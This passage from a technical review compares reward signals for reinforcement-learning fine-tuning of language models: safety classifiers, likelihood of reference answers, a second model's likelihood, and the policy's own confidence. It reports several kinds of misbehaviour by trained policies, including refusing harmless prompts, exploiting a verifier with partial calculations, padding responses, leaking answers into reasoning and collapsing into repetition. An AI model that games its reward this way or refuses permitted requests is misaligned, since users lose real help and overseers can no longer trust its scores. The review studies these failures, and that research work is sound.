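| Qwen3Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3Guard + WorldPM | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

With the classifier as the only reward, the policy refused almost everything in the safety test. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so refusing only the harmful ones would give a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the reported rate covers the whole test, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of ordinary requests, fell by only one point, so it probably learned to refuse anything that resembled a harmful request.

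This is partly because all the training prompts were harmful, so refusing was never a mistake. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective raises the probability of every safe answer to a prompt by the same factor, so the objective does not by itself favour refusals. But a network probably learns to refuse much faster than it learns to give safe and useful replies, because refusing works on every harmful prompt, while a useful reply has to be different each time.

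The classifier may add its own bias. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that several safety classifiers partly rely on refusal wording when they label a response harmless, because refusals in common training sets are almost always labeled harmless.

Adding WorldPM solved the refusal problem, but by the stricter judge, the resulting policy was 13 points less safe than the one trained on the classifier alone. With reasoning switched on, its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The policy was still far safer than the original model and refused less often. In this design, the classifier only has to identify unacceptable answers, while the trained reward model ranks the rest.

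Changing the training prompts can also prevent blanket refusal. Kim and Kumar add harmless prompts and score the answers to them for helpfulness with a trained reward model and a prompted language model. The moderation service scores only the answers to harmful prompts. A policy that refuses everything then scores poorly on the harmless prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also rewards safety and helpfulness separately, and adds ambiguous prompts that look harmful but are not. This gave a better balance between safety and refusal than using one general preference model for every prompt.

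A trained reward model does not always prevent over-refusal either. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists excessive caution as one way policies exploit reward models trained on preferences.

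## The likelihood of a known answer as a reward

A classifier only recognises the categories its makers chose, so it cannot check whether the answer to a chemistry question is correct. But many training sets include a reference answer, which lets the developer use the policy itself to compute the reward. The policy writes out its reasoning, then the developer replaces the policy's final answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the policy assigns to it. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward.

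The method replaces rule-based checkers and trained verifiers. A rule-based checker works for numbers and short formulas but often rejects correct answers in free text. A trained verifier, a network trained to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference, needs training data and takes up memory during training. Measuring the reference answer's probability takes a single pass of the policy over existing text, with no word-by-word generation. In *NOVER* (2025), which presents one of several such methods, the measurement took about 5% of training time.

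### Four versions of the reward

Suppose the reference answer has L tokens. Let pₜ be the probability that the policy gives to token t after reading the prompt, its own reasoning and the reference's earlier tokens. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability of the whole answer as the reward. Their method is called VeriFree:

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L.

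Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L) / L.

Another option is the log-probability, which is the quantity that ordinary language-model training maximises:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, score a group of G samples together. If Pᵢ is the probability of the reference answer after the i-th piece of reasoning, the reward in their method, JEPO, is

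log((P₁ + P₂ + … + P_G) / G).

VeriFree is the closest to an exact checker. Suppose that, after some reasoning, the policy gives the reference answer 30% of the time. A checker that scores one sampled answer returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always returns 0.3. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's doesn't depend on which answer is sampled. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never increases the variance of the training update.

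The versions behave very differently on long answers. The table compares two pieces of reasoning for a 200-token reference answer. Each token in the answer has a probability of 0.90 given the first piece of reasoning and 0.91 given the second.

| Reward | Tokens at 0.90 | Tokens at 0.91 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000064 | 0.0000000057 |
| Average token probability | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
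| Log-probability | −21.1 | −18.9 | 2.2 |

The better reasoning makes the answer nine times as probable, but the probability reward barely changes because both values are almost zero. For an answer of two tokens, the same improvement per token would raise the probability from 0.81 to 0.83, a large enough change to learn from.

GRPO's rescaling would partly hide this problem. But small differences in per-token probability multiply into large ratios over a whole answer, so the single best sample in a group would usually get most of the credit.

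A single unlikely token affects an answer's log-probability much more than it affects the average of the token probabilities. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and the first then rises to 0.05, which could happen if the reasoning used a synonym closer to the reference's wording. The product rises fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, and the log-probability rises from −5.1 to −3.5, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging therefore keeps the penalty for a difference in wording small, but it does the same for one wrong token that changes the meaning.

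JEPO's formula corrects a bias in the plain log-probability. If two pieces of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the policy's overall chance of answering correctly is about 45%, whose logarithm is −0.8. The average of the two log-probabilities is much lower, at −3.5, because the one failed attempt counts very heavily. To give each sample its own credit, JEPO takes the full group's reward and subtracts the reward computed without that sample. The good reasoning then gets 6.1 and the bad reasoning gets −0.7.

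In these methods, the policy also computes the reward, so changing its parameters changes the reward directly. The update in VeriFree, JEPO and the plain log-probability reward therefore includes a second term, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer with the policy's own reasoning placed before it.

### Comparisons with checkers and trained verifiers

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, using the likelihood of the known answer as the reward. For comparison, they trained a baseline with rewards from an existing 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which was trained on judgments from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested both policies on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas.

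| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (%) | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3 | 47.2 | 59.8 |
| Trained verifier | 47.0 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| VeriFree | 46.9 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

VeriFree also led by 0.3 to 0.9 points on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions. It therefore replaced the verifier without loss, but this result covers only very short answers, because the researchers kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens.

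Yu and colleagues removed that limit by averaging the token probabilities. They trained on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and averaged the results over seven benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.9 | 35.6 | 19.9 |
| Rule-based checker | 52.6 | 38.5 | 25.3 |
| Trained verifier | 52.0 | not tested | not tested |
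| VeriFree | 49.4 | not tested | not tested |
| RLPR | 53.6 | 42.3 | 26.0 |

The lead over the trained verifier is only 1.6 points, and the verifier's row comes from General Reasoner, another group's model with its own training recipe. Here VeriFree did worse than the verifier, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' finding. Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree on an older Qwen model and found that its results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt template. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues' template lowered its score by 8 points. Each group's method won in its own tests, so likelihood rewards and small trained verifiers probably perform about equally well.

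RLPR includes two other changes. First, it subtracts the score that the reference answer would get with no reasoning, and it sets negative results to zero. The subtraction alone is the same for every sample in a group, so it cancels out of the advantages. The cutoff has an effect because it gives a score of zero to all reasoning that makes the answer less probable. Second, RLPR skips prompts on which all samples score about the same. Removing either change lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, from 55.4% to about 52.6%. Going back from the average to the product of probabilities lowered it to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

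Human labels support the reward more directly. Yu and colleagues had annotators mark sampled answers to 100 questions as right or wrong, then measured how often each scorer ranked a right answer above a wrong one, which is one minus the selection error. On general questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.61, the trained verifier scored 0.69, and RLPR's reward scored at least 20% higher than the verifier. In mathematics, RLPR's reward led the verifier by about 2%. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, used only to compute the probabilities, beat the verifier. A checker that gives only 1 or 0 produces many ties, which lowers its score on this measure.

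*NOVER* reports a case in which the policy exploited a trained verifier. The policy wrote only the first steps of a calculation, and the verifier completed the calculation instead of judging the answer, then gave an unearned reward. This exploit does not work on a likelihood reward, which discards the policy's answer. On questions from the WebInstruct dataset, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 30.0% accuracy with that verifier, 33.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 36.6% with NOVER's likelihood reward.

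Using the likelihood of a known answer as the reward helps less when an exact checker exists. On the MATH dataset, Tang and colleagues found that JEPO and a reward from a symbolic algebra program gave similar test results, although the policy trained with the program did better on the training questions. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a checker works better when the checker is good.

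### Probability against log-probability

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared all these versions under the same conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter chat models, one Llama and one Qwen. Two of their four datasets had short mathematical answers: MATH, with 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with 39,000. The other two, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions), had about 50,000 examples each, with long answers that no program can check.

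The next table shows the share of mathematics problems each policy solved when it always chose the most likely next token. The checker rewarded only exact matches with the reference.

| Success rate (%) | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Exact checker | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
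| Probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

All three likelihood rewards matched the checker or did slightly better. Fine-tuning on the bare answers failed because it taught the models to answer without reasoning. These results support using a reference-based reward much more strongly than the BLEU results did, since BLEU never clearly beat fine-tuning on the same references.

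These runs used 32 samples per prompt. With four samples, the log-probability reward did worse than the checker in three of the four columns, by 1.5 to 1.7 points. JEPO did better than the checker in three columns. With only two runs per setting, differences of this size are uncertain.

The rewards differed much more in perplexity, which measures how improbable the reference answer is under the policy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy assigns to the answer's tokens is 1/2.

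| Perplexity of the reference answer | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 8.9 | 137.3 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Exact checker | 13.9 | 8.3 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| Probability | 7.1 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 15.3 |
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

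A low perplexity means that the policy rarely gives the correct answer almost no probability. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 1% to almost nothing, the probability reward drops by only 0.01, while the log-probability can drop without limit. Training on log-probability therefore leaves some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers accuracy when a developer samples answers at random instead of taking the most likely token. With random sampling, the log-probability policies solved 7 to 13 percentage points fewer problems than the policies trained with the checker. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that random sampling also explains why the plain log-probability did poorly in Tang and colleagues' tests on MATH.

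The probability reward failed on the long answers, as expected from the arithmetic. The next table gives perplexity, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. A count of 5 means no reasoning, because the count includes the formatting.

| Perplexity (reasoning length) | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
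| Fine-tuning on answers | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only log-probability rewards perform well in every setting. But the average token probability comes very close. It did equally well on the mathematics problems and trailed by at most 0.03 on the long answers, so its main weakness is a somewhat higher perplexity in mathematics.

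On long answers, the log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler and takes less compute. The comparison is also little evidence of answer quality, because it measures perplexity, which is the training reward in another form. A policy could assign high probability to a reference proof and still write bad proofs of its own.

### Why the reasoning disappears

In all four long-answer settings, the policies trained on log-probability almost stopped reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause in the untrained models. Among samples for the same question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. Group-based training compares these samples, so it pushed the policy towards shorter reasoning from the start of training. In mathematics, reasoning length also fell but later recovered, presumably because a short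 numerical answer is hard to predict without working it out.

Long answers may need less separate reasoning. When the policy scores the hundredth token of a reference proof, it has already read the first 99, so its own reasoning adds little. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that a long answer gives the network time to do some of the reasoning internally.

The logarithm may add to the pressure. *RLP* (2025), which uses a similar reward during pretraining, proves that the average log-probability equals the logarithm of the average probability only if the prediction is the same whatever the reasoning. Otherwise, variation between samples lowers the reward. A policy can avoid this reduction by writing reasoning that doesn't affect the prediction, or by writing none.

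Attempts to preserve the reasoning did not improve the results. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both kept the reasoning longer but lowered the log-probability of the reference answers. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model to give reference answers after its own reasoning, the reasoning stabilised at 100 to 200 tokens, but the policy only matched fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did beat fine-tuning on proofs with JEPO, measured by likelihood, after training about ten times as long.

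Other rewards can also have this effect. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when the reward checked only its final label.

### Credit for individual tokens

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, provide further evidence for the log-probability reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 21,000 questions from mathematics and other subjects, and compared log-probability with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

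| Average accuracy (%) | Mathematics and science (7 tests) | General knowledge (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Correct or incorrect | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The two simple rewards tied in mathematics and science, but log-probability did better on all four general tests. That fits the idea that log-probability helps most where exact matching is unreliable.

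GeneralThinker, the method in the last row, also distributes credit among the tokens in the reasoning. It compares each token's probability under the current policy, with the correct answer added to the prompt, to its probability under the original policy without the answer. Tokens that become more probable when the answer is known get more credit. The method limits these adjustments so that they can't turn a reward for good reasoning into a penalty. Without such limits, accuracy on the general tests fell to 34.3%, lower than with the plain log-probability reward. More than half of GeneralThinker's gain over log-probability in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, which has only 40 questions, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

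### What a policy can exploit

The fixed reference answer prevents the simplest form of cheating, in which a policy earns reward by becoming more confident in whatever it writes. The policy must instead raise the probability of a text it did not choose. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for the likelihood of the policy's own response, without a reference answer. The responses more than tripled in length and became highly repetitive, and their rated quality halved.

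A policy can raise the likelihood of the known answer without reasoning well. *NOVER* reports the clearest failures. Its method ranks samples by the perplexity of the reference answer, which early versions computed with a separate, frozen copy of the model. Some runs produced very long, garbled reasoning, while in others the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a word naming the subject of the question. The paper attributes both failures to the growing mismatch between the frozen scorer and the changing policy.

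The formula probably contributed to the long outputs. NOVER divides the average negative log-probability by 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens) before taking the exponential to get perplexity, and it gives more reward for lower perplexity. If the average is 1, the perplexity is 1.35 with 10 reasoning tokens and 1.13 with 1,000, so a model can increase its reward by adding tokens that have no effect on the answer.

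NOVER stopped the failures with three changes. It updates the scorer every 100 steps by moving it a tenth of the way towards the policy, adds a reward for samples that achieve lower perplexity with fewer tokens than others in the group, and gives no reward to samples with broken formatting. The paper reports that training then stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps. Using the policy as its own scorer therefore looks less dangerous here than using an outdated copy.

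A policy that scores itself may also learn to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues describe a sample whose reasoning leads to 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. The supervised term in the log-probability reward still trains the policy to answer 6. VeriFree weights that term by the probability of the reference answer, which is small after such a mistake. This is a hypothesis about the training formula, and Zhou and colleagues did not test it separately.

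Another risk is that the reasoning states an answer without deriving it. A policy that already suspects the answer can write it down at once and repeat it, or it can list several candidates. If the reasoning narrows the answer to four equally likely options, the correct one gets a log-probability of −1.4, compared with −6.9 if the policy is confidently wrong and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001. The log-probability policies are less accurate under random sampling, which shows that they hedge in their answers but is only indirect evidence that they would hedge in their reasoning.

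*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats leakage as a serious risk in a related setting, where one model rewrites questions to help another solve them. The rewriting model could succeed by putting the answer into the question, so the method penalises it if the rewritten question alone makes the correct answer too predictable. NOVER rewards the same drop in perplexity, which can occur whether the text works out the answer or gives it away. Piao and Park mention a similar weakness in GeneralThinker, whose credit for individual tokens may favour those that hint at the answer.

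A correct answer worded differently from the reference causes a pessimistic error. If the reference is "8/5" and the reasoning concludes 1.6, the probability of "8/5" may be low even though the reasoning is right. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in mathematics by training with several equivalent forms of each reference answer, which improved accuracy only slightly. However, explanations and proofs have many more equivalent forms than short mathematical answers. *DARL* (2026) modifies this family of rewards to encourage more varied answers.

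The method also depends on the policy sometimes producing useful reasoning by chance. *NOVER* includes a test in which some questions rest on a false premise, such as asking what a person thought of a conversation they had missed. The correct response is that the question has no answer, but the base model rarely said so. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 23.4% after training with NOVER and 29.7% after supervised fine-tuning, because fine-tuning trained it directly on reference answers that contained the refusals.

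## A second model's likelihood as a reward

The likelihood rewards described so far need a reference answer, which many open-ended prompts lack. A developer can instead measure how probable the policy's response is under a second language model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) trained small language models on this score alone, with no reference answers or preference labels. The second model, called the verifier, stays frozen throughout training and generates no text.

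### How the reward works

Let q be the verifier. Cross-Model Entropy, or CME, is the verifier's surprise at each token of the response, and the reward is its negative:

rₜ = −CMEₜ = log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If the verifier gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Australia is", the reward for that token is −0.1. The reward for "Sydney", with a probability of 0.05, would be −3.0. One pass of the verifier over the finished response gives the rewards for all its tokens.

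The policy and the verifier often split text into tokens differently, so Gorbett and Shirazi match the tokens by character position. When a verifier token spans two of the policy's tokens, they divide its log-probability between the two in proportion to the number of characters it shares with each.

GRPO normally gives a whole response one advantage. Here it computes a separate advantage at each position, comparing, for example, the tenth token of one response with the tenth tokens of the seven others in the group. The responses usually differ by that point, so part of the comparison depends on which response happens to be in the middle of a stock phrase.

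For the log-probability of a whole response, there is an exact relation between the reward and the verifier. Averaging over responses from the policy π,

KL(π ‖ q) = E[log π(y | x)] − E[log q(y | x)].

The first average is −H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. Rearranging gives

E[log q(y | x)] = −KL(π ‖ q) − H(π).

Maximising the reward therefore moves the policy towards the verifier but also lowers the policy's entropy. Suppose the verifier gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that copies these probabilities gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always gives the first response gets −0.69. The best policy under this reward always gives the verifier's most probable response.

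A KL penalty towards the original policy π₀ would limit this. The optimal policy would then be proportional to π₀(y | x) · q(y | x)^β, where β is again the inverse of the penalty's coefficient, so a larger penalty means a smaller β and a weaker pull towards the verifier. Gorbett and Shirazi say that such a penalty limits drift towards the verifier, but their training details list its coefficient as zero.

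### Win rates

Training used 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but not its preference labels. The policies had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and came from four model families. The verifier was one of Google's Gemma models, though the paper gives three different names for it. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the results on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, with a tie counted as half a win.

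The last two columns compare each model, before and after training, with a chat model that its original developer built from the same family.

| Starting model | Wins over starting model (%) | Wins over chat model, before (%) | Wins over chat model, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4 | 23.0 | 34.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B, fine-tuned | 61.4 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
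| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5 | – | – |

All six policies beat their starting models. With 805 prompts, the standard error is up to 1.8 points, so the gains for the two finished chat models in the last rows are within two standard errors of zero. BLEU also helped base models much more than a finished chat model.

Gorbett and Shirazi write that CME matches a model trained on preferences. Their evidence is the OLMo row, which compares CME with a chat model trained from the same fine-tuned starting point using DPO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. CME lost narrowly to the chat model, with a win rate of 44.0%. The starting model already won 40.8%, so CME closed about a third of the gap to 50%. Against a small Gemma chat model, the two policies were closer, at 36.2% for CME and 37.6% for DPO. Gorbett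 and Shirazi did not test substitution directly by training a policy with a reward model on the same prompts.

Gorbett and Shirazi compared CME with RENT, a method from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) that rewards the policy's own confidence. When training started from the pretrained Qwen model, the RENT-trained model beat the starting model 58.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the CME-trained model. The RENT results for Llama are hard to reconcile. The RENT-trained Llama roughly tied with the chat model it started from (50.5%), but it beat the pretrained Llama only 67.0% of the time, while the chat model beat the pretrained Llama 92.8% of the time. Gorbett and Shirazi also write in their limitations section that they did not run RENT, even though they report these results.

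### Changing the verifier

To test whether the verifier's knowledge matters, Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight verifiers. One was a network with random weights, and the other seven had between 270 million and about 4 billion parameters.

| Verifier | Wins over starting model (%) | Wins over Qwen chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Random weights | 55.8 | 22.8 |
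| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemma, about 4 billion parameters | 70.0 | 34.0 |

Every trained verifier led to a win rate of at least 59.2% against the starting model, higher than the random verifier's. Win rates generally rose with verifier size, but a larger Qwen verifier was no better than a small one.

The random verifier's 55.8% is significantly above 50%, so some of the gain does not come from the verifier's knowledge. Gorbett and Shirazi ran this control only on Qwen, the model family in which random rewards had already improved math performance.

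Qwen scoring itself, without any second model, accounts for 13 of the 20 points by which the best policy beat the starting model. Against the Qwen chat model, self-scoring accounts for only 2 of a possible 11 points. Apparently, a policy can beat a rambling base model just by becoming more predictable, but it needs a capable verifier to approach a good chat model.

### How well surprise detects errors

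Before anyone trained on this score, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested it on fixed answers in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. (They call it cross-model perplexity and use "cross-model entropy" for a different quantity.) They measured how often a verifier assigned higher perplexity to a wrong answer than to a right one, where 0.5 is chance. The average over pairs of models was 0.73 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

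The score fails when both models make the same mistake. When a Qwen model checked the trivia answers of a Mistral model of the same size and nearly equal accuracy, the result was 0.42, worse than chance. The score can also penalise a correct answer for its wording. On GSM8K, having the verifier solve the problem itself and checking whether the two answers agreed reached 0.90, but took much more computing time.

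These figures probably overstate how well the score would work as a reward. Gorbett and Jana compared answers to different questions, so a verifier could do well partly by assigning lower likelihood to answers to hard questions. That doesn't help in GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question.

### Probable text and good text

The main objection to CME is that a response can be unsurprising because it is dull, conventional or repetitive, not only because it is right. Researchers knew this from work on decoding, the step that turns a language model's probabilities into text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared human writing with the output of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. The human text was much less probable per token, while language models gave high probability to repeating a phrase in a loop. The paper's proposed explanation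 is that people avoid stating the obvious. If so, larger models with the same training objective would be unlikely to solve the problem. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) reports that in machine translation the most probable output is often an empty string.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages from GPT-2 that covered a wide range of probabilities. Quality ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation of random names and symbols had a log-probability of −229, a sensible one had −86, and one that repeated the prompt had −23.

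Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were past the turning point, so a developer who checked the reward on such samples would find that more probable text was better and miss the region that optimisation pushes text into. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that human-like text has close to the average information content of natural language, not the lowest. If so, a safer reward would penalise text for being too predictable as well as too surprising.

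More recent human ratings of high-probability text are also low. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), beam search, which looks for the most probable text, had the lowest average rating of the decoding methods, 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for human text.

Some of Gorbett and Shirazi's examples fit the objection. The original Qwen chat model answers only "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The CME policy adds that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than 3 million people. All three claims are false, but descriptions of capitals often contain claims like these. The policy does better on some other prompts. For instance, it correctly gives "bonsoir" as the French for "good evening", while the DPO model gives "bonjour".

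The judges may also share the reward's bias toward predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the language models it tested gave higher ratings to text that was more predictable to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges favoured responses from their own model family, and adjusting for predictability shrank that preference by 61%, although the cause remains unclear. A policy that learns to write predictable text could therefore get higher ratings from language-model judges without writing better responses, and agreement between two such judges does not rule this out. Gorbett and Shirazi used no human ratings. One response they list as a win says that the heroine of Roald Dahl's *Matilda* has a supportive family, but in the book her parents neglect her, as the losing response said.

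### Distillation from the second model

Distillation trains a small student model to behave like a larger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an American AI company, uses the reward

log q(yₜ | …) − log π(yₜ | …),

where q is the teacher and π the student. Averaged over the student's responses, the second term adds back the entropy that CME leaves out. The best policy is then a copy of the teacher, not a policy that repeats its most probable response.

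Gorbett and Shirazi accept that their method, CME, is closely related to on-policy distillation, but they describe the verifier as a critic rather than a target to copy. They argue that GRPO uses only relative scores within a group and that the KL penalty limits drift. However, using relative scores changes the size of the updates more than their direction, and the argument about drift doesn't apply to a run without the KL penalty. CME is best seen as on-policy distillation without the entropy term.

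This explains why stronger verifiers usually gave better results. It also means that "label-free" needs the same qualification here as it does for references written by stronger models, because the verifier's makers had already trained it to follow instructions. Gorbett and Shirazi did not report a comparison with the obvious baseline of fine-tuning the policy on the verifier's own answers to the 5,000 prompts.

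Other results suggest that training a student on a teacher's scores can work better than having it imitate the teacher. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, using a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The share of problems solved on one benchmark rose from 57.9% to 61.7% when the teacher scored the student's own attempts. It fell to 54.8% when the student imitated the teacher's attempts, though the researchers had not filtered out the failed ones. The gain from scoring shows that a second model's likelihood can be useful for larger policies and long tasks, at least with the entropy term included.

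### When the second model favours bad text

Thinking Machines calls its reward "unhackable", meaning that a low divergence from the teacher always indicates behaviour that is desirable by the teacher's standards. Later experiments show that a teacher can give high scores to text it would almost never generate.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs on mathematics problems, one that succeeded and one that collapsed. Training converged smoothly in both. The table shows the collapsed run, in which Qwen3-4B taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model.

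| | Accuracy (%) | Responses cut off at the length limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The fault could be detected before training. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's responses into ten groups by the teacher's reward. In the successful setting, the groups with higher rewards had shorter and more accurate responses. In the setting that later collapsed, the group with the highest rewards had the longest and most repetitive responses, almost none of them correct.

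A likely reason is that the teacher scores each token given everything before it. Once a response starts repeating itself, more repetition is easy to predict. Thinking Machines observed a milder case, in which a wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from earlier mistakes.

Averaging the reward over tokens creates another loophole. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the average reward rose while accuracy fell. Some student models padded their responses, while others wrote a safe opening sentence and stopped. If a wrong solution of 100 tokens has a total reward of −20, its average is −0.2, but adding 300 filler tokens with a reward of zero raises the average to −0.05.

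Wang and colleagues also found that the most accurate of their four teachers produced the worst student, which scored about 2% on a hard mathematics test. That teacher gave higher rewards to the student's wrong answers than to its right ones. A verifier's own ability therefore does not fully predict how well it will score a weaker model's text, despite the trend in Gorbett and Shirazi's experiments.

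The teacher does not cause every collapse. One of He and colleagues' students became severely repetitive while its training loss fell, but they suspect a flaw in a loss function that covered only the student's most probable tokens. The version that scored only the sampled token stayed stable. Falling perplexity doesn't rule out collapse either. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), which used a different reward, perplexity fell as the samples collapsed into a few repeated tokens.

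Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that CME could make the policy drift towards the verifier's style or collapse onto the responses the verifier scores highest. They argue that a policy can exploit its own self-consistency more easily than a model from another family, and they saw neither failure. But their runs made only one pass through 5,000 prompts, at most a few hundred updates, and they did not test longer training or larger policies. The collapses described above happened even with the entropy term, which CME lacks, so CME has less protection against them.

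Cui and colleagues raised their collapsed student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 10.2% to 13.2% by ignoring responses that hit the length limit. Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 16.4% and avoided the collapse, because that student rarely wrote the repetitive text that the teacher overrated.

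## The model's own confidence as a reward

A developer can also reward a policy for its own confidence, which requires no labels, reference answers or second model. The score comes from the probabilities the policy computes as it writes, or from how often its samples agree. The assumption is that a language model is usually right when it is confident, so raising confidence should raise accuracy. Several groups reported in 2025 that accuracy did rise, but longer runs in 2026 showed it eventually falling.

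### Four measures of confidence

Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the policy gives to token v at position t of a response y with T tokens, and let V be the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The main rewards are:

- Negative token entropy: (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)
- Self-certainty: −(1/(T·V)) · Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))
- Sequence probability: p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T), or the average logarithm of these factors
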